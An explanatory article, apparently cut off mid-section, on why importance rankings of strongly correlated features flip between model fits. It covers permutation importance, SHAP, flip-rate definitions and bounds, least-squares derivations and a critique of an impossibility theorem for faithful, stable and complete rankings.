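# Why importance rankings of strongly correlated features change from one model fit to the next

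## Importance scores, correlated features and repeated fits

A feature importance score measures how much a predictive model relies on one of its inputs. Analysts usually rank the inputs by score, and people act on the ranking. For example, a biologist picks the top gene for follow-up, or a lender names the top factor as the reason for refusing a loan. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, training the model again may swap their ranks while its predictions hardly change. The flip rate is the probability that two independent trainings order a pair of inputs differently.

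A feature is one column of a data table, such as income or age, and the target is the column to predict. A training algorithm takes the table and returns a fitted model, a function that turns a row of feature values into a prediction. Many algorithms make random choices during training, and a number called the random seed fixes those choices, so a given dataset and seed produce one fit.

### Two ways to score a feature

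Permutation importance measures how much a model relies on a feature by shuffling that feature's values across rows, leaving the other columns unchanged, and recording how much the model's error rises. The statistician Leo Breiman used the method in *Random Forests* to study a type of model that is otherwise hard to interpret.

In this example, a model predicts 3A + B, and the data has four rows with A = 1, 2, 3, 4, B = 0, 1, 0, 1 and true outcomes 4, 8, 8, 12. The shuffle swaps the first value with the second and the third with the fourth.

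| Column shuffled | Predictions | Mean squared error | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 7, 9, 13 | 1 | |
| A | 6, 4, 12, 10 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 4, 6, 10, 12 | 2 | 1 |

So A scores 9 and B scores 1. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended the idea to any model and called it "model reliance". They define it as the ratio of the two errors (10 for A and 2 for B here) and note that the difference would also work. Their version averages over all pairings of one row's value with another row's remaining data, so the result doesn't depend on a single random shuffle. They also distinguish it from deleting a feature and retraining, which compares two models and so does not measure how much either one relies on the feature.

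*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides the difference between a single prediction and the model's average output among the features. It reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the expected output. Suppose the average output is 10 and the output for one loan applicant is 20. The expected output is 14 when only income is revealed and 12 when only debt is revealed. If income is revealed first, it gets 4 points and debt gets the remaining 6. If debt is revealed first, it gets 2 points and income gets 8. SHAP averages the two orders, giving income 6 points and debt 4, which add up to the 10-point difference.

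For M features the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where S runs over the sets of features that leave out i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The factor with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. To compute v(S), something has to stand in for the unknown features. Whether the stand-in values respect or ignore their correlation with the known ones matters a good deal for collinear features.

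These are values for one applicant. Across a whole dataset, features are usually ranked by the mean of their absolute SHAP values over all rows. If a second applicant has −2 for income and +6 for debt, the mean is (6 + 2)/2 = 4 for income and (4 + 6)/2 = 5 for debt. Debt then ranks above income, although income ranked higher for the first applicant.

For a linear model whose features are treated as independent, Lundberg and Lee's formula gives each feature a SHAP value equal to its coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean, i.e. coefficient × (value − mean). For the model 3A + B, this gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 0.5, while permutation importance gave 9 and 1. The two methods use different scales, so only their rankings are comparable.

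### Collinearity

Correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two features follow a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect rising line, −1 for a perfect falling one, and 0 when there is no linear relation. Collinearity means strong correlation.

Measurements of a tumour's size show how strongly features can be correlated. A circle's perimeter is 2π times its radius, so the two have a correlation of exactly 1. Area grows with the square of the radius, but the curve is almost straight over a limited range. For circles with radii of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 millimetres, radius and area have a correlation of 0.996. Real outlines are irregular, which lowers these correlations a little. The Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, a standard test case with 30 features computed from images of needle biopsies, includes all three measurements. Of its 435 pairs of features, 21 have a correlation above 0.9 in absolute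 value (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*).

### Three models that predict almost equally well

Suppose Y = X1 + X2 plus random noise of variance 1. X1 and X2 are normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.99. Three candidate linear models predict Y as 2X1, 2X2 and X1 + X2.

| Model | Mean squared error | Mean absolute SHAP (X1, X2) | Permutation score (X1, X2) | Order |
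|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·X1 | 1.02 | 1.60, 0 | 7.96, 0 | X1 first |
| 2·X2 | 1.02 | 0, 1.60 | 0, 7.96 | X2 first |
| X1 + X2 | 1.00 | 0.80, 0.80 | 2.00, 2.00 | tie |

The first model, 2·X1, misses the target by X2 − X1 in addition to the noise, and that difference has a variance of only 2(1 − ρ) = 0.02. On a test set of 100 rows, the gap between this model's error and that of the third model, X1 + X2, has a standard error of about 0.028, which is larger than the gap itself. An analyst with such a test set can't reliably pick the third model over the first. Yet both scoring methods correctly give all the importance to X1 in the first model and to X2 in the second.

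The ranking can also reverse between models with more even weights than these. Any model of the form w·X1 + (2 − w)·X2 has an error 0.02·(w − 1)² above the minimum. Changing w from 1.1 to 0.9 reverses the ranking but leaves the error the same, at 0.0002 above the minimum.

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this multiplicity the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. He illustrated it with a regression that may use any five of 30 variables, which allows about 140,000 choices. He wrote out three such equations with errors within 1% of each other, and only the eighth variable appeared in more than one of them. He observed that each equation "tells a different story about which variables are important."

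Fisher and colleagues formalized this idea as the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a chosen class whose expected loss exceeds a reference model's by at most a tolerance ε. With X1 + X2 as the reference and ε = 0.02, the set includes w·X1 + (2 − w)·X2 for every w from 0 to 2. Across these models, reliance on X1, measured as a ratio of errors, ranges from 1 (no reliance) to about 8.8, and a score computed from one fitted model gives only one value in that range.

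Breiman also examined real data, the records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 variables. Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron had earlier drawn 500 bootstrap samples (random resamples of the patients, with repeats allowed) and selected important variables in each. None of the four variables originally selected appeared in more than 60% of the samples, and Diaconis and Efron concluded that the selection deserved little trust. In Breiman's random forest, variables 12 and 17 stood out, and they turned out to be highly correlated. Either one alone predicted with an error of 14.3%, and using both did no better. He argued that the two were stand-ins for each other, so that when one entered a model the other stayed out, and each "automatically" appeared less than half the time. This slightly overstates the effect, because one of them could still appear more than half the time even if they never appeared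 together. But his explanation fits the ten samples whose selections Diaconis and Efron printed, since one or the other variable appears in seven of them.

### The model classes

Ordinary least squares, the simplest form of linear regression, picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors on the training data. The lasso adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. The coefficients in each of the three models in the table above sum to 2, so the models have the same penalty, and small chance variations in the data can decide which of two collinear features keeps a nonzero coefficient.

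A decision tree predicts by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one feature. A random forest combines many trees by averaging their outputs or taking a vote. Each tree is trained independently on a random resample of the rows, with a random selection of features available at each test. Boosted trees are trained in sequence, and each new tree fits the errors left by earlier trees, so an early choice between two collinear features affects what remains for later trees to fit. XGBoost is a widely used program for training boosted trees.

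A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error.

### Seed variation and data variation

Two fits of the same kind of model can differ because the algorithm made different random choices on the same data (seed variation) or because the training data changed (data variation). Breiman described an example of each. He trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, starting from new random weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He also found that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree that predicted almost as well.

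Ordinary least squares has exactly one solution for each dataset, as long as no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. The random seed has no effect, so refitting the model on the same data always gives the same ranking.

Fitting the model to new data can change the ranking. In the earlier example, Y = X1 + X2 with ρ = 0.99 and noise of variance 1, suppose each dataset has n = 100 rows. The sum of the two estimated coefficients has mean 2 and varies little between datasets, with a standard deviation of √(2/(n(1 + ρ))), or about 0.10. Their difference has mean 0 and a standard deviation of √(2/(n(1 − ρ))), or about 1.41. One sample might produce coefficients of 1.7 and 0.3, and the next 0.3 and 1.7. Because the two features play identical roles, a second dataset reverses their order half the time. If the features were uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the difference would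 be only a tenth as large, but the order of two equally important features would still be random.

Whether the importance rankings from boosted trees change with the random seed depends on the model's settings. XGBoost has options to train each tree on a random part of the rows or columns. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, switched both off and trained 50 models on the same data with different seeds, and all 50 gave identical rankings. So a test that changes only the seed can show perfect stability even when the ranking would change with a new sample.

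In *First-Mover Bias*, Caraker and colleagues measured how much of the variance in importance scores came from the dataset and how much from the model seed. They simulated data with 50 features in groups of five, correlated at 0.9 within each group, and crossed seven data seeds with seven model seeds to get 49 fits. Differences between datasets accounted for 37.6% of the variance and differences between model seeds for 40.6%. The rest came from their interaction and noise. The 40.6% probably includes more than the effect of the seed alone, because the procedure kept the best of 30 models with different tuning settings, and a new seed could also change the settings.

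With very little data, the random seed can largely determine which features are selected. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026), a benchmark on coral heat stress, compared two ways of selecting features. Selections based on a neural network's gradients agreed across seeds on the same data no better than random picks would (0.00 to 0.06, where 1 means identical). Selections based on a t-test, which has no seed, scored 1.00. This case is extreme because there were only 13 samples and the network's weights had hardly moved from their random starting values when the gradient scores were computed.

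Many experiments mix the two sources. In the main breast-cancer runs of *The Attribution Impossibility*, each seed also drew a new split between training and test data, which Caraker and colleagues acknowledge as a confound. Data variation is harder to observe outside simulations, since an analyst usually has only one dataset. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) describes the usual substitute, refitting the model on bootstrap samples or random subsets of the data. These samples overlap heavily, so refitting on them only approximates the variation across fresh datasets.

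A third source of variation, which can be mistaken for either of these, is the way SHAP values are estimated. Exact values take a lot of computation for many models, so common programs estimate them from a random sample of background rows, and the scores can change even when the fitted model does not. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe an applicant in a German credit dataset for whom two runs on the same neural network gave entirely different top-three features for the same confident refusal. They used 100 background rows, a common choice, and looked at explanations of single predictions; scores averaged over many rows may be steadier. Retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than resampling the background on their smaller datasets, which had 392 and 988 rows, but less on the two with about 45,000 rows.

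## How the flip rate is defined and what bounds it

The flip rate for a pair of features, j and k, is the probability that two independent fits rank them in opposite orders, whatever makes the fits differ. Let p be the probability that a fit gives j a higher importance score than k. If scores never tie, k scores higher with probability 1 − p, and the minority share is min(p, 1 − p). The fits disagree if the first ranks j higher and the second ranks k higher, or the reverse. Each case has probability p(1 − p), so the flip rate is 2p(1 − p).

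Suppose 15 of 50 fits put j below k, so the minority share is 15/50 = 0.30. The 50 fits form 1,225 pairs, of which 15 × 35 = 525, or 42.9%, disagree. The formula 2p(1 − p) with p = 0.7 gives 42%, which is slightly lower because it also pairs each fit with itself, and a fit can't disagree with itself. Counting distinct pairs gives the better estimate, since over many repetitions of the experiment it averages exactly 2p(1 − p) for the true p. Neither estimate is precise, because the experiment has 50 independent observations, not 1,225. A 95% confidence interval for the minority share runs from about 19% to 44%.

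The value of p depends on what varies between fits. For ordinary least squares and two features with identical roles, p is 1/2 if each fit uses a fresh dataset, but 0 or 1 if only the seed changes. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what changed between the fits.

### Two measures with one name

Researchers use "flip rate" for both quantities, sometimes within one paper. In a survey of public datasets, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models per dataset and divided the smaller count by 20, which gives a minority share. In an experiment on unbalanced classes, they instead counted the pairs of models that disagreed.

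| Minority share | Flip rate, 2p(1 − p) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 30% | 42% |
| 40% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% |

When reversals are rare, the flip rate is nearly twice the minority share, and both are 50% when the fits split evenly. A reported "48%" could therefore mean a 48–52 split if it is the minority share, or a 40–60 split if it is the flip rate. If 2 of 20 fits reverse the majority's ranking of two features, the minority share is 10%, but 36 of the 190 pairs of fits disagree, so the flip rate is 18.9%. A rule that calls a ranking unstable above 10% would flag this one if it used the flip rate, but not if it used the minority share.

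The flip rate also depends on how ties are handled. The lasso often produces ties by giving both members of a pair a coefficient of zero. If ties are left unbroken, the probability that two fits strictly disagree is 2 × P(j ahead) × P(k ahead). When each feature leads in 20% of fits and they tie in the other 60%, the flip rate is 8% by this formula, 50% if ties are broken at random, and 32% if they are always broken in favour of the column that comes first in the table.

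### The ceiling of one half

The flip rate equals 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)², so its maximum is 1/2, which it reaches only when the fits split evenly. The curve is flat near this maximum, so even a 40–60 split gives a flip rate of 48%. Flip rates in the high forties can therefore come from quite different splits.

Measured flip rates can slightly exceed 1/2. If M fits split evenly, (M/2)² of the M(M − 1)/2 distinct pairs disagree, a share of M/(2(M − 1)). This is 0.526 for 20 fits, 0.517 for 30 and 0.510 for 50. In their experiment on unbalanced classes, Caraker and colleagues trained 30 models and found a maximum of 0.517 at every imbalance from 1:3 to 1:20, the value a 15–15 split gives.

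*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) uses the same measure for how often classifiers disagree about one individual. If B₀ of B classifiers predict one class and B₁ the other, the share of disagreeing pairs is 2B₀B₁/(B(B − 1)). "Self-consistency" is one minus this share and ranges from 1 down to slightly below 0.5, for the reason just given.

A small number of fits allows only a few possible values, so a reader can often work out which measure a table contains. For some simulations with 20 models, Caraker and colleagues report values such as 0.479, 0.505 and 0.526. A minority share cannot exceed 0.5, and these values match 91, 96 and 100 disagreeing pairs out of the 190 pairs of models, which result from splits of 7–13, 8–12 and 10–10.

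The measured minority share has the opposite bias. It can't exceed 1/2, so chance imbalances always lower it. For a pair that truly splits evenly, it averages about 41% with 20 fits and 31% with five.

### From gap and noise to a minority share

Label the two features j and k so that j's average score across fits is at least as high as k's. Let D be j's score minus k's score in one fit. Across fits, D has mean Δ ≥ 0 (the gap) and standard deviation σ (the noise). A fit reverses the average order when D is below zero.

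If D follows a normal distribution, it equals Δ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. It is negative when Z < −Δ/σ, and so

minority share = Φ(−Δ/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Caraker and colleagues give this formula, calling the result the flip rate. Only the gap-to-noise ratio matters, so doubling the gap has the same effect as halving the noise. (Averaging scores over M independent fits leaves the gap alone and divides the noise by √M.)

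| Δ/σ | Minority share if D is normal | Flip rate if D is normal | Upper bound for any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | none below 50% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 42.7% | none below 50% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 26.7% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.4% | 20% |

The last column applies to the minority share and comes from Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean and variance of D:

P(D ≤ 0) ≤ 1/(1 + (Δ/σ)²).

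The proof applies Markov's inequality to (Δ − D + u)², where u > 0. If D ≤ 0, then Δ − D + u is at least Δ + u, which happens with probability at most (σ² + u²)/(Δ + u)². Setting u = σ²/Δ minimizes this expression and gives the bound.

At ratios up to 1, the bound tells us nothing new because it is 50% or more, and a minority share can't exceed 50% anyway. Above 1, the bound is informative but weak. It guarantees a minority share of at most 5% only when the ratio is at least about 4.4, whereas 1.64 is enough if the distribution is normal.

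The flip rate has no matching positive lower bound. Suppose D is 0.1 in 90% of fits and 10.1 in the other 10%. D is always positive, so the order never reverses. But its mean is 1.1 and its standard deviation is 3, and for that ratio of 0.37 the normal formula gives a minority share of 36%. A model that usually gives j a small lead and occasionally a much larger one would behave like this.

The same construction works for any positive gap Δ and any noise level σ. Let D equal Δ − σ√(q/(1 − q)) with probability 1 − q, and Δ + σ√((1 − q)/q) with probability q. The mean is Δ and the standard deviation is σ whatever q is, and both values are positive when q is small enough. Flips can be rare even when the gap is zero. If D is 1 in 99% of fits and −99 in the rest, its mean is zero and its minority share is 1%.

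Skew in D can also make the feature with the higher average score rank lower in most fits. If D is −0.1 in 80% of fits and 2 in the other 20%, its mean is 0.32, so j has the higher average score even though k scores higher in four fits out of five. This can't happen if D is normally distributed, because its mean and median are then equal.

### An error term that guarantees nothing

Caraker and colleagues add an error term to the normal formula and describe it as a "completeness guarantee" for scores that are not normal. It comes from the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits how far the distribution of an average of n independent observations can be from normal. The limit is

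C × γ/(σ³√n),

where γ is the mean of |D − Δ|³, and the best constant they have available for C is 0.4748.

The theorem is useful for averages because its error term shrinks as n grows. But a flip depends on the score difference in a single fit, so n = 1. Since γ is at least σ³ for every distribution, the error term is then at least about 0.47, which is too large to be useful for a quantity that lies between 0 and 0.5. A better constant wouldn't fix this, because no constant below about 0.41 can work in general.

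When D is exactly normal, γ is about 1.6σ³, so the error term is 0.76 even though the formula is exact. When the gap is ten times the noise, the theorem's error bound is still at least 47 percentage points, while Cantelli's inequality limits the minority share to 1%.

Caraker and colleagues call the correction "negligible" for boosted trees, citing a test of normality. They trained 50 models on the breast cancer data and applied the Shapiro–Wilk test to the score differences of all 435 feature pairs. The p-value was above 0.10 for 412 pairs. This is decent evidence that the formula is close to right on this dataset, but it does not make the bound small, and 50 values per pair would not reveal mild departures from normality.

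For the lasso, where a score is often either zero or clearly positive, they recommend using min(p, 1 − p) directly. That seems like the right default for every model, because anyone with enough fits to estimate Δ and σ can also count how many of them reverse the order, without assuming anything about the distribution.

### How well the formula matches real fits

Caraker and colleagues compared the formula with observed reversals for 1,325 correlated feature pairs from six datasets.

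| Δ/σ | Pairs | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 674 | 18.0% | 40.1% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 261 | 22.9% | 22.7% |
| 1 to 1.28 | 99 | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| 1.28 to 1.96 | 63 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 1.96 to 3 | 115 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 and above | 113 | 0% | 0% |

The observed values must be minority shares. If they were pairwise flip rates, the prediction for ratios between 0.5 and 1 would be about 35%, not 23%.

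The normal formula agrees well with the observed flip rates for pairs with a ratio above 0.5, but it fails below 0.5, where just over half of the pairs fall. It gives at least 30.9% for any pair in that lower band, while the observed average is 18%, so the pairs' positions within the band can't explain the gap. Small samples don't explain it either, since an evenly split pair would still average 31% with only five fits. The score differences in this band therefore can't be close to normal.

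A likely reason is that many of these features hardly matter to the model. Suppose both features in a pair score zero in 80% of fits, and each is ahead in 10%. The average gap is zero and the formula gives 50%, but in a strict count each order occurs in only 10% of fits. Caraker and colleagues describe something similar in a dataset of handwritten digits, where many pixels had almost no importance, and both the standardized gap and the flip rate were near zero for many pairs. They don't test whether this explains the calibration result.

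They call the formula "conservative" because it overstates reversals at low ratios. An analyst who uses it as a warning there will, on average, get false alarms rather than missed flips. But it shouldn't be used to estimate how often weak features swap places. It also isn't conservative for ratios from 1 to 1.28, where the observed rate is somewhat above the prediction.

When the ratio and the reversals come from the same fits, some of the agreement between them is automatic. Caraker and colleagues checked this on the breast cancer data for a related statistic, the standardized gap Z (described below). Its correlation with the flip rate was −0.89, compared with −0.56 in purely random scores for 50 models and 30 features. The relationship in the real data is therefore stronger than chance produces, but a fairer test would estimate the ratio from one set of fits and count the reversals in another.

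### Where the two measures get mixed up

Using the minority share in place of the flip rate can make a prediction inaccurate. Caraker and colleagues predicted how many of the 435 feature pairs in the breast cancer data two independently trained models would order differently. This prediction requires each pair's flip rate, but their formula uses the minority share, Φ(−Δ/σ), for pairs in different correlated groups. They predicted 26.8 disagreements and observed 36.6.

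If a pair's minority share is q, its flip rate is q multiplied by 2(1 − q), a factor between 1 and 2. Applying this factor to every pair would put the prediction between 26.8 and 53.6, a range that includes the observed value. Using the minority share instead of the flip rate might therefore explain the entire shortfall, although the exact correction depends on the individual pairs.

Their test for unstable pairs involves a different confusion. The test statistic is Z = |mean gap| / (σ/√M), the gap-to-noise ratio multiplied by √M. When Z is at least 1.96, they describe the pair's ranking as stable, with a flip rate of at most 2.5% plus a correction of order 1/√M. The correction makes up most of this bound. Z = 1.96 corresponds to a ratio of 0.88 and a minority share of 19% with five fits, and to a ratio of 0.28 and a minority share of 39% with 50 fits.

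So a pair can pass the test easily and still reverse in more than a third of fits. A large Z shows which feature has the higher average score. Whether the next fit gives the same order depends on Δ/σ, which doesn't grow as the analyst trains more models.

### What correlation does in least squares

The formula uses the gap and the noise as inputs. Ordinary least squares is simple enough that we can derive both and see where correlation enters the formula.

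Let the outcome be Y = βⱼXⱼ + βₖXₖ + error, where the error has standard deviation s. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. With n rows, the estimated coefficients bⱼ and bₖ have

Var(bⱼ) = Var(bₖ) = s²/(n(1 − ρ²)),

Cov(bⱼ, bₖ) = −ρs²/(n(1 − ρ²)).

The covariance is negative when ρ is positive, so if one coefficient comes out too high, the other tends to come out too low. The variance of their difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance:

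Var(bⱼ − bₖ) = 2s²(1 + ρ)/(n(1 − ρ²)) = 2s²/(n(1 − ρ)).

By the same steps the variance of the sum is 2s²/(n(1 + ρ)), so the data pin down the total effect of the two features but not how to divide it. (An introductory passage in Caraker and colleagues has s²/(1 − ρ) for the variance of the difference, without the factor 2 or the sample size. Their later formal statement agrees with the one here.)

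When a linear model's features are on the same scale, SHAP ranks them by the absolute size of their coefficients, provided the scores treat the features as independent. Permutation importance on the training data gives the same order, since the expected rise in squared error is about 2b² for a coefficient b. The absolute value of bⱼ is larger than that of bₖ exactly when (bⱼ − bₖ)(bⱼ + bₖ) is positive. If both true coefficients are positive, and large enough relative to the error that the estimated sum is reliably positive, the order depends only on the sign of bⱼ − bₖ, even if one of the estimates is negative.

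So the ratio to put into the normal formula is

(βⱼ − βₖ) × √(n(1 − ρ)/2) / s.

Take n = 1,000, s = 1 and a true difference of 0.1, for instance coefficients of 0.55 and 0.45.

| ρ | Standard deviation of bⱼ − bₖ | Ratio | Minority share | Flip rate | Rows for a 5% minority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 2.24 | 1.3% | 2.5% | 540 |
| 0.9 | 0.141 | 0.71 | 24% | 36% | 5,400 |
| 0.99 | 0.447 | 0.22 | 41% | 48% | 54,000 |
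| 0.999 | 1.414 | 0.07 | 47% | 50% | 540,000 |

The true effects are the same in every row. About one dataset in 80 gives the wrong order at zero correlation, but at 0.99 the wrong order is almost as common as the right one. Sample size and correlation affect the flip rate only through n(1 − ρ), so 1,000 observations at a correlation of 0.99 are as informative about the order as 10 observations with uncorrelated features.

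The signs of the effects matter too. If the coefficients are 0.55 and −0.45, their absolute sizes still differ by 0.1, but now the sum is 0.1 and the difference is 1. Positive correlation makes the sum easier to estimate, and at ρ = 0.9 the minority share is only about 0.1%, compared with 24% when both effects are positive. The hard case is two positively correlated features that push the outcome in the same direction. (Reversing the sign of one feature turns this into a negative correlation with opposite effects, which is equally hard.)

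### Equal effects flip without any correlation

If βⱼ = βₖ, the ratio is zero for every ρ and every n, so the minority share is 50% even when the features are uncorrelated.

This doesn't depend on least squares. Suppose the training algorithm treats all columns alike and the two features are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. Swapping their columns then turns any dataset into an equally likely one and exchanges the two scores. So j is ahead exactly as often as k, and without ties each leads half the time, whether or not the features are correlated.

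Caraker and colleagues use this symmetry argument to show that both orders must occur, as their impossibility theorem requires. They assume ρ > 0 and list ρ = 0 among the "escapes" from the result. But ρ = 0 is not an escape for features with exactly equal effects, because in finite samples two such features swap places as often when they are uncorrelated as when they are highly correlated.

One of Caraker and colleagues' own simulations in *First-Mover Bias* fits this. The five features in each group have equal effects, and stability is the average rank correlation between repeated runs on fresh data. For the best of 30 tuned models, stability was 0.972 when the features were uncorrelated and 0.958 at a within-group correlation of 0.9. Two thirds of the second score's shortfall from 1 was therefore present without any correlation.

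Those numbers look high because a rank correlation over 50 features barely changes when neighbouring features swap places. If every run put the ten groups in the right order and shuffled the features within each group at random, the average rank correlation would still be 0.990, even though either order would be equally likely for all 100 within-group pairs. The observed values are lower, presumably because the weaker groups also overlapped. Their effects were close together, and one group had no effect.

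The 50% figure also assumes that each fit gets its own dataset. On a single dataset, one of the two features will usually predict slightly better by chance, and refits with new seeds may keep ranking it first. Suppose that j ranks above k for 90% of seeds in half of all datasets, and k ranks above j for 90% of seeds in the other half. Two fits on different datasets then disagree half the time, but two fits on the same dataset disagree only 18% of the time. Symmetry between the features therefore doesn't imply that changing only the seed reverses the order half the time.

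Correlation destabilizes the order of pairs with unequal effects. It inflates the noise until it hides a real difference, so a pair that would have had a stable order flips about as often as a tied pair. In the example, a difference of 0.1 was enough for a reliable order at ρ = 0 but had almost no effect on the order at ρ = 0.999.

Correlation also makes the flips larger, which the flip rate doesn't measure. Two features with equal effects have a flip rate of 50% at any correlation, but their estimated coefficients are typically ten times as far apart at ρ = 0.99 as at ρ = 0. In each fit, one feature then seems to matter far more than the other.

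### More data removes the flips between unequal effects

For any fixed correlation below 1 and any true difference between positive coefficients, the ratio grows with √n, so the minority share falls to zero as the dataset grows. In the table, each additional 9 in the correlation multiplies the number of data rows required by ten. Halving the difference between the coefficients quadruples the number required.

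In least squares, the order of two features with equal effects is a coin flip at every finite sample size, but their coefficients converge to the same value, so perfect estimates would be tied. With unequal effects, perfect estimates give the correct order. Caraker and colleagues argue that their result is qualitatively different from this classical problem of imprecise estimates because the ranking of symmetric features is a coin flip "even with infinite data and perfect estimates", which is not quite right for least squares.

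The claim is stronger for models that stay random however much data they get. If the seed still changes which of two features a model relies on after sampling noise has become negligible, then σ does not shrink to zero and more rows won't remove all the flips. Whether that happens depends on the training algorithm and on how the score divides credit between features that carry the same information.

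## The proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete

An analyst who publishes one ranking of features usually wants it to describe the fitted model, stay the same after a refit and give every feature a definite place. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of correlated features can do all three. Their four-line proof depends almost entirely on its one assumption, that different fits order the same pair of features differently.

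### The requirements and the proof

Write φⱼ(f) for the score of feature j in fit f, and j ≻ k when the ranking puts j above k. The three requirements are:

- **Faithful:** j ≻ k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every fit.
- **Complete:** for any two features, either j ≻ k or k ≻ j.

(SHAP has a property that is also called completeness, namely that the scores for a prediction add up to its difference from the average output. It is unrelated.)

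The assumption is the Rashomon property. For every pair j and k in a correlated group, some fit f has φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) and some other fit f′ has φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′). The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a ranking meets all three requirements. By completeness it puts one feature of the pair on top, say j ≻ k.
2. By stability, j ≻ k holds for every fit, including f′.
3. But f′ scores k higher, so faithfulness to f′ requires k ≻ j.
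4. A ranking can't put each of two features above the other, so no such ranking exists.

The definitions alone don't justify step 4, because a relation that puts every feature above every other would satisfy all three. The computer-checked version of the proof explicitly rules out such a relation.

The proof also doesn't need completeness. Faithfulness to f requires j ≻ k, and faithfulness to f′ requires k ≻ j, so a stable ranking can't be faithful to both, whether or not it orders every pair. By this definition, even a tie is unfaithful to any fit that scores the two features differently. This is hard to reconcile with Caraker and colleagues' summary of the theorem as "pick two" and their recommendation of ties as a way to keep faithfulness and stability.

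Their summary does hold under a weaker definition, which counts a ranking as faithful if it never contradicts a fit's scores. The four-line proof still works, but it now depends on completeness. Any two of the three requirements can also be met together. A single fit's own ranking is faithful to that fit and complete, alphabetical order is stable and complete, and a ranking that ties every disputed pair is faithful and stable.

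Alphabetical order is also a counterexample to the same paper's broader claim that every method is either an unstable ranking from a single fit or an average over fits that reports ties. Alphabetical order is perfectly stable and has no ties. The proof rejects such rankings as suboptimal, but that doesn't show that they don't exist.

### Swapping two features

The definition of the Rashomon property doesn't require f and f′ to predict well. If any model counts, the property holds almost everywhere, since the models 2·X1 and 2·X2 order the features differently regardless of the data. The theorem matters in practice only if both orders occur among models that an analyst would accept or that training would return. Caraker and colleagues argue that both do, from symmetry and, separately, from the shape of the loss.

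The symmetry argument covers exchangeable pairs. Take any model f that scores j above k, and build f′ by exchanging the two inputs, so that f′(xⱼ, xₖ, …) = f(xₖ, xⱼ, …). Then

E[loss(f′(X), Y)] = E[loss(f(X with j and k swapped), Y)] = E[loss(f(X), Y)].

The first step is the definition of f′. For example, if f is 1.1·X1 + 0.9·X2, then f′ is 0.9·X1 + 1.1·X2. The second step holds because swapping the features leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged, so f′ relies on k exactly as f relies on j, and the scores swap too. The proof also requires the class of models to contain f′. Linear models, trees and neural networks meet this requirement unless someone has built in a preference between the two features.

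So an equally good model with the opposite order always exists, but training might never return it. The argument therefore also needs a training algorithm that treats all columns alike. As explained earlier, each feature is then ahead equally often when every fit gets a fresh dataset:

P(j ahead) = P(k ahead) = (1 − t)/2,

where t is the probability of a tie. If t is below 1, both orders occur and the Rashomon property follows. If t is 0, any fixed strict order disagrees with exactly half the fits, whether it comes from an expert, the alphabet or last year's model.

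Caraker and colleagues argue that t is always 0 because the correlation in a finite sample is almost never a rational number. They call this argument informal, and it isn't right in general. A lasso with a heavy enough penalty gives every feature a coefficient of zero in every fit, so t is 1 and the property fails. The claim also conflicts with their idealized model of boosted trees, in which one feature in a group of m ranks first and the others tie. Two given features then tie with probability (m − 2)/m. In a group of five that is 60%, and a fixed order contradicts only 20% of fits. The impossibility theorem still holds, because it only requires that both orders occur sometimes.

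For groups of m exchangeable features, a fixed ranking has an expected Spearman correlation of 0 with the ranking from a random fit, not −1/(m − 1) as they also claim. Their value would make a fixed ranking worse than guessing. Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks. If all orders are equally likely, every feature has the same average rank, (m + 1)/2, so the expected covariance with any fixed list is zero.

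With three features, the six possible orders have correlations of 1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1 with a fixed order. These average to 0, but the formula gives −0.5. With two features, the formula gives −1, which would mean that the fixed order is always wrong, but the same paper proves that it is right half the time. The mistake may come from the fact that −1/(m − 1) is the correlation between the ranks of two different features within one random ranking.

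### A flat direction in the loss

The other argument is based on how quickly the loss rises when credit shifts from one feature to the other. Let θ be the model's parameters, and let θ* be the value of θ that minimizes the expected loss. Suppose the two features have equal positive parameters at θ*, and that a larger parameter means a higher score.

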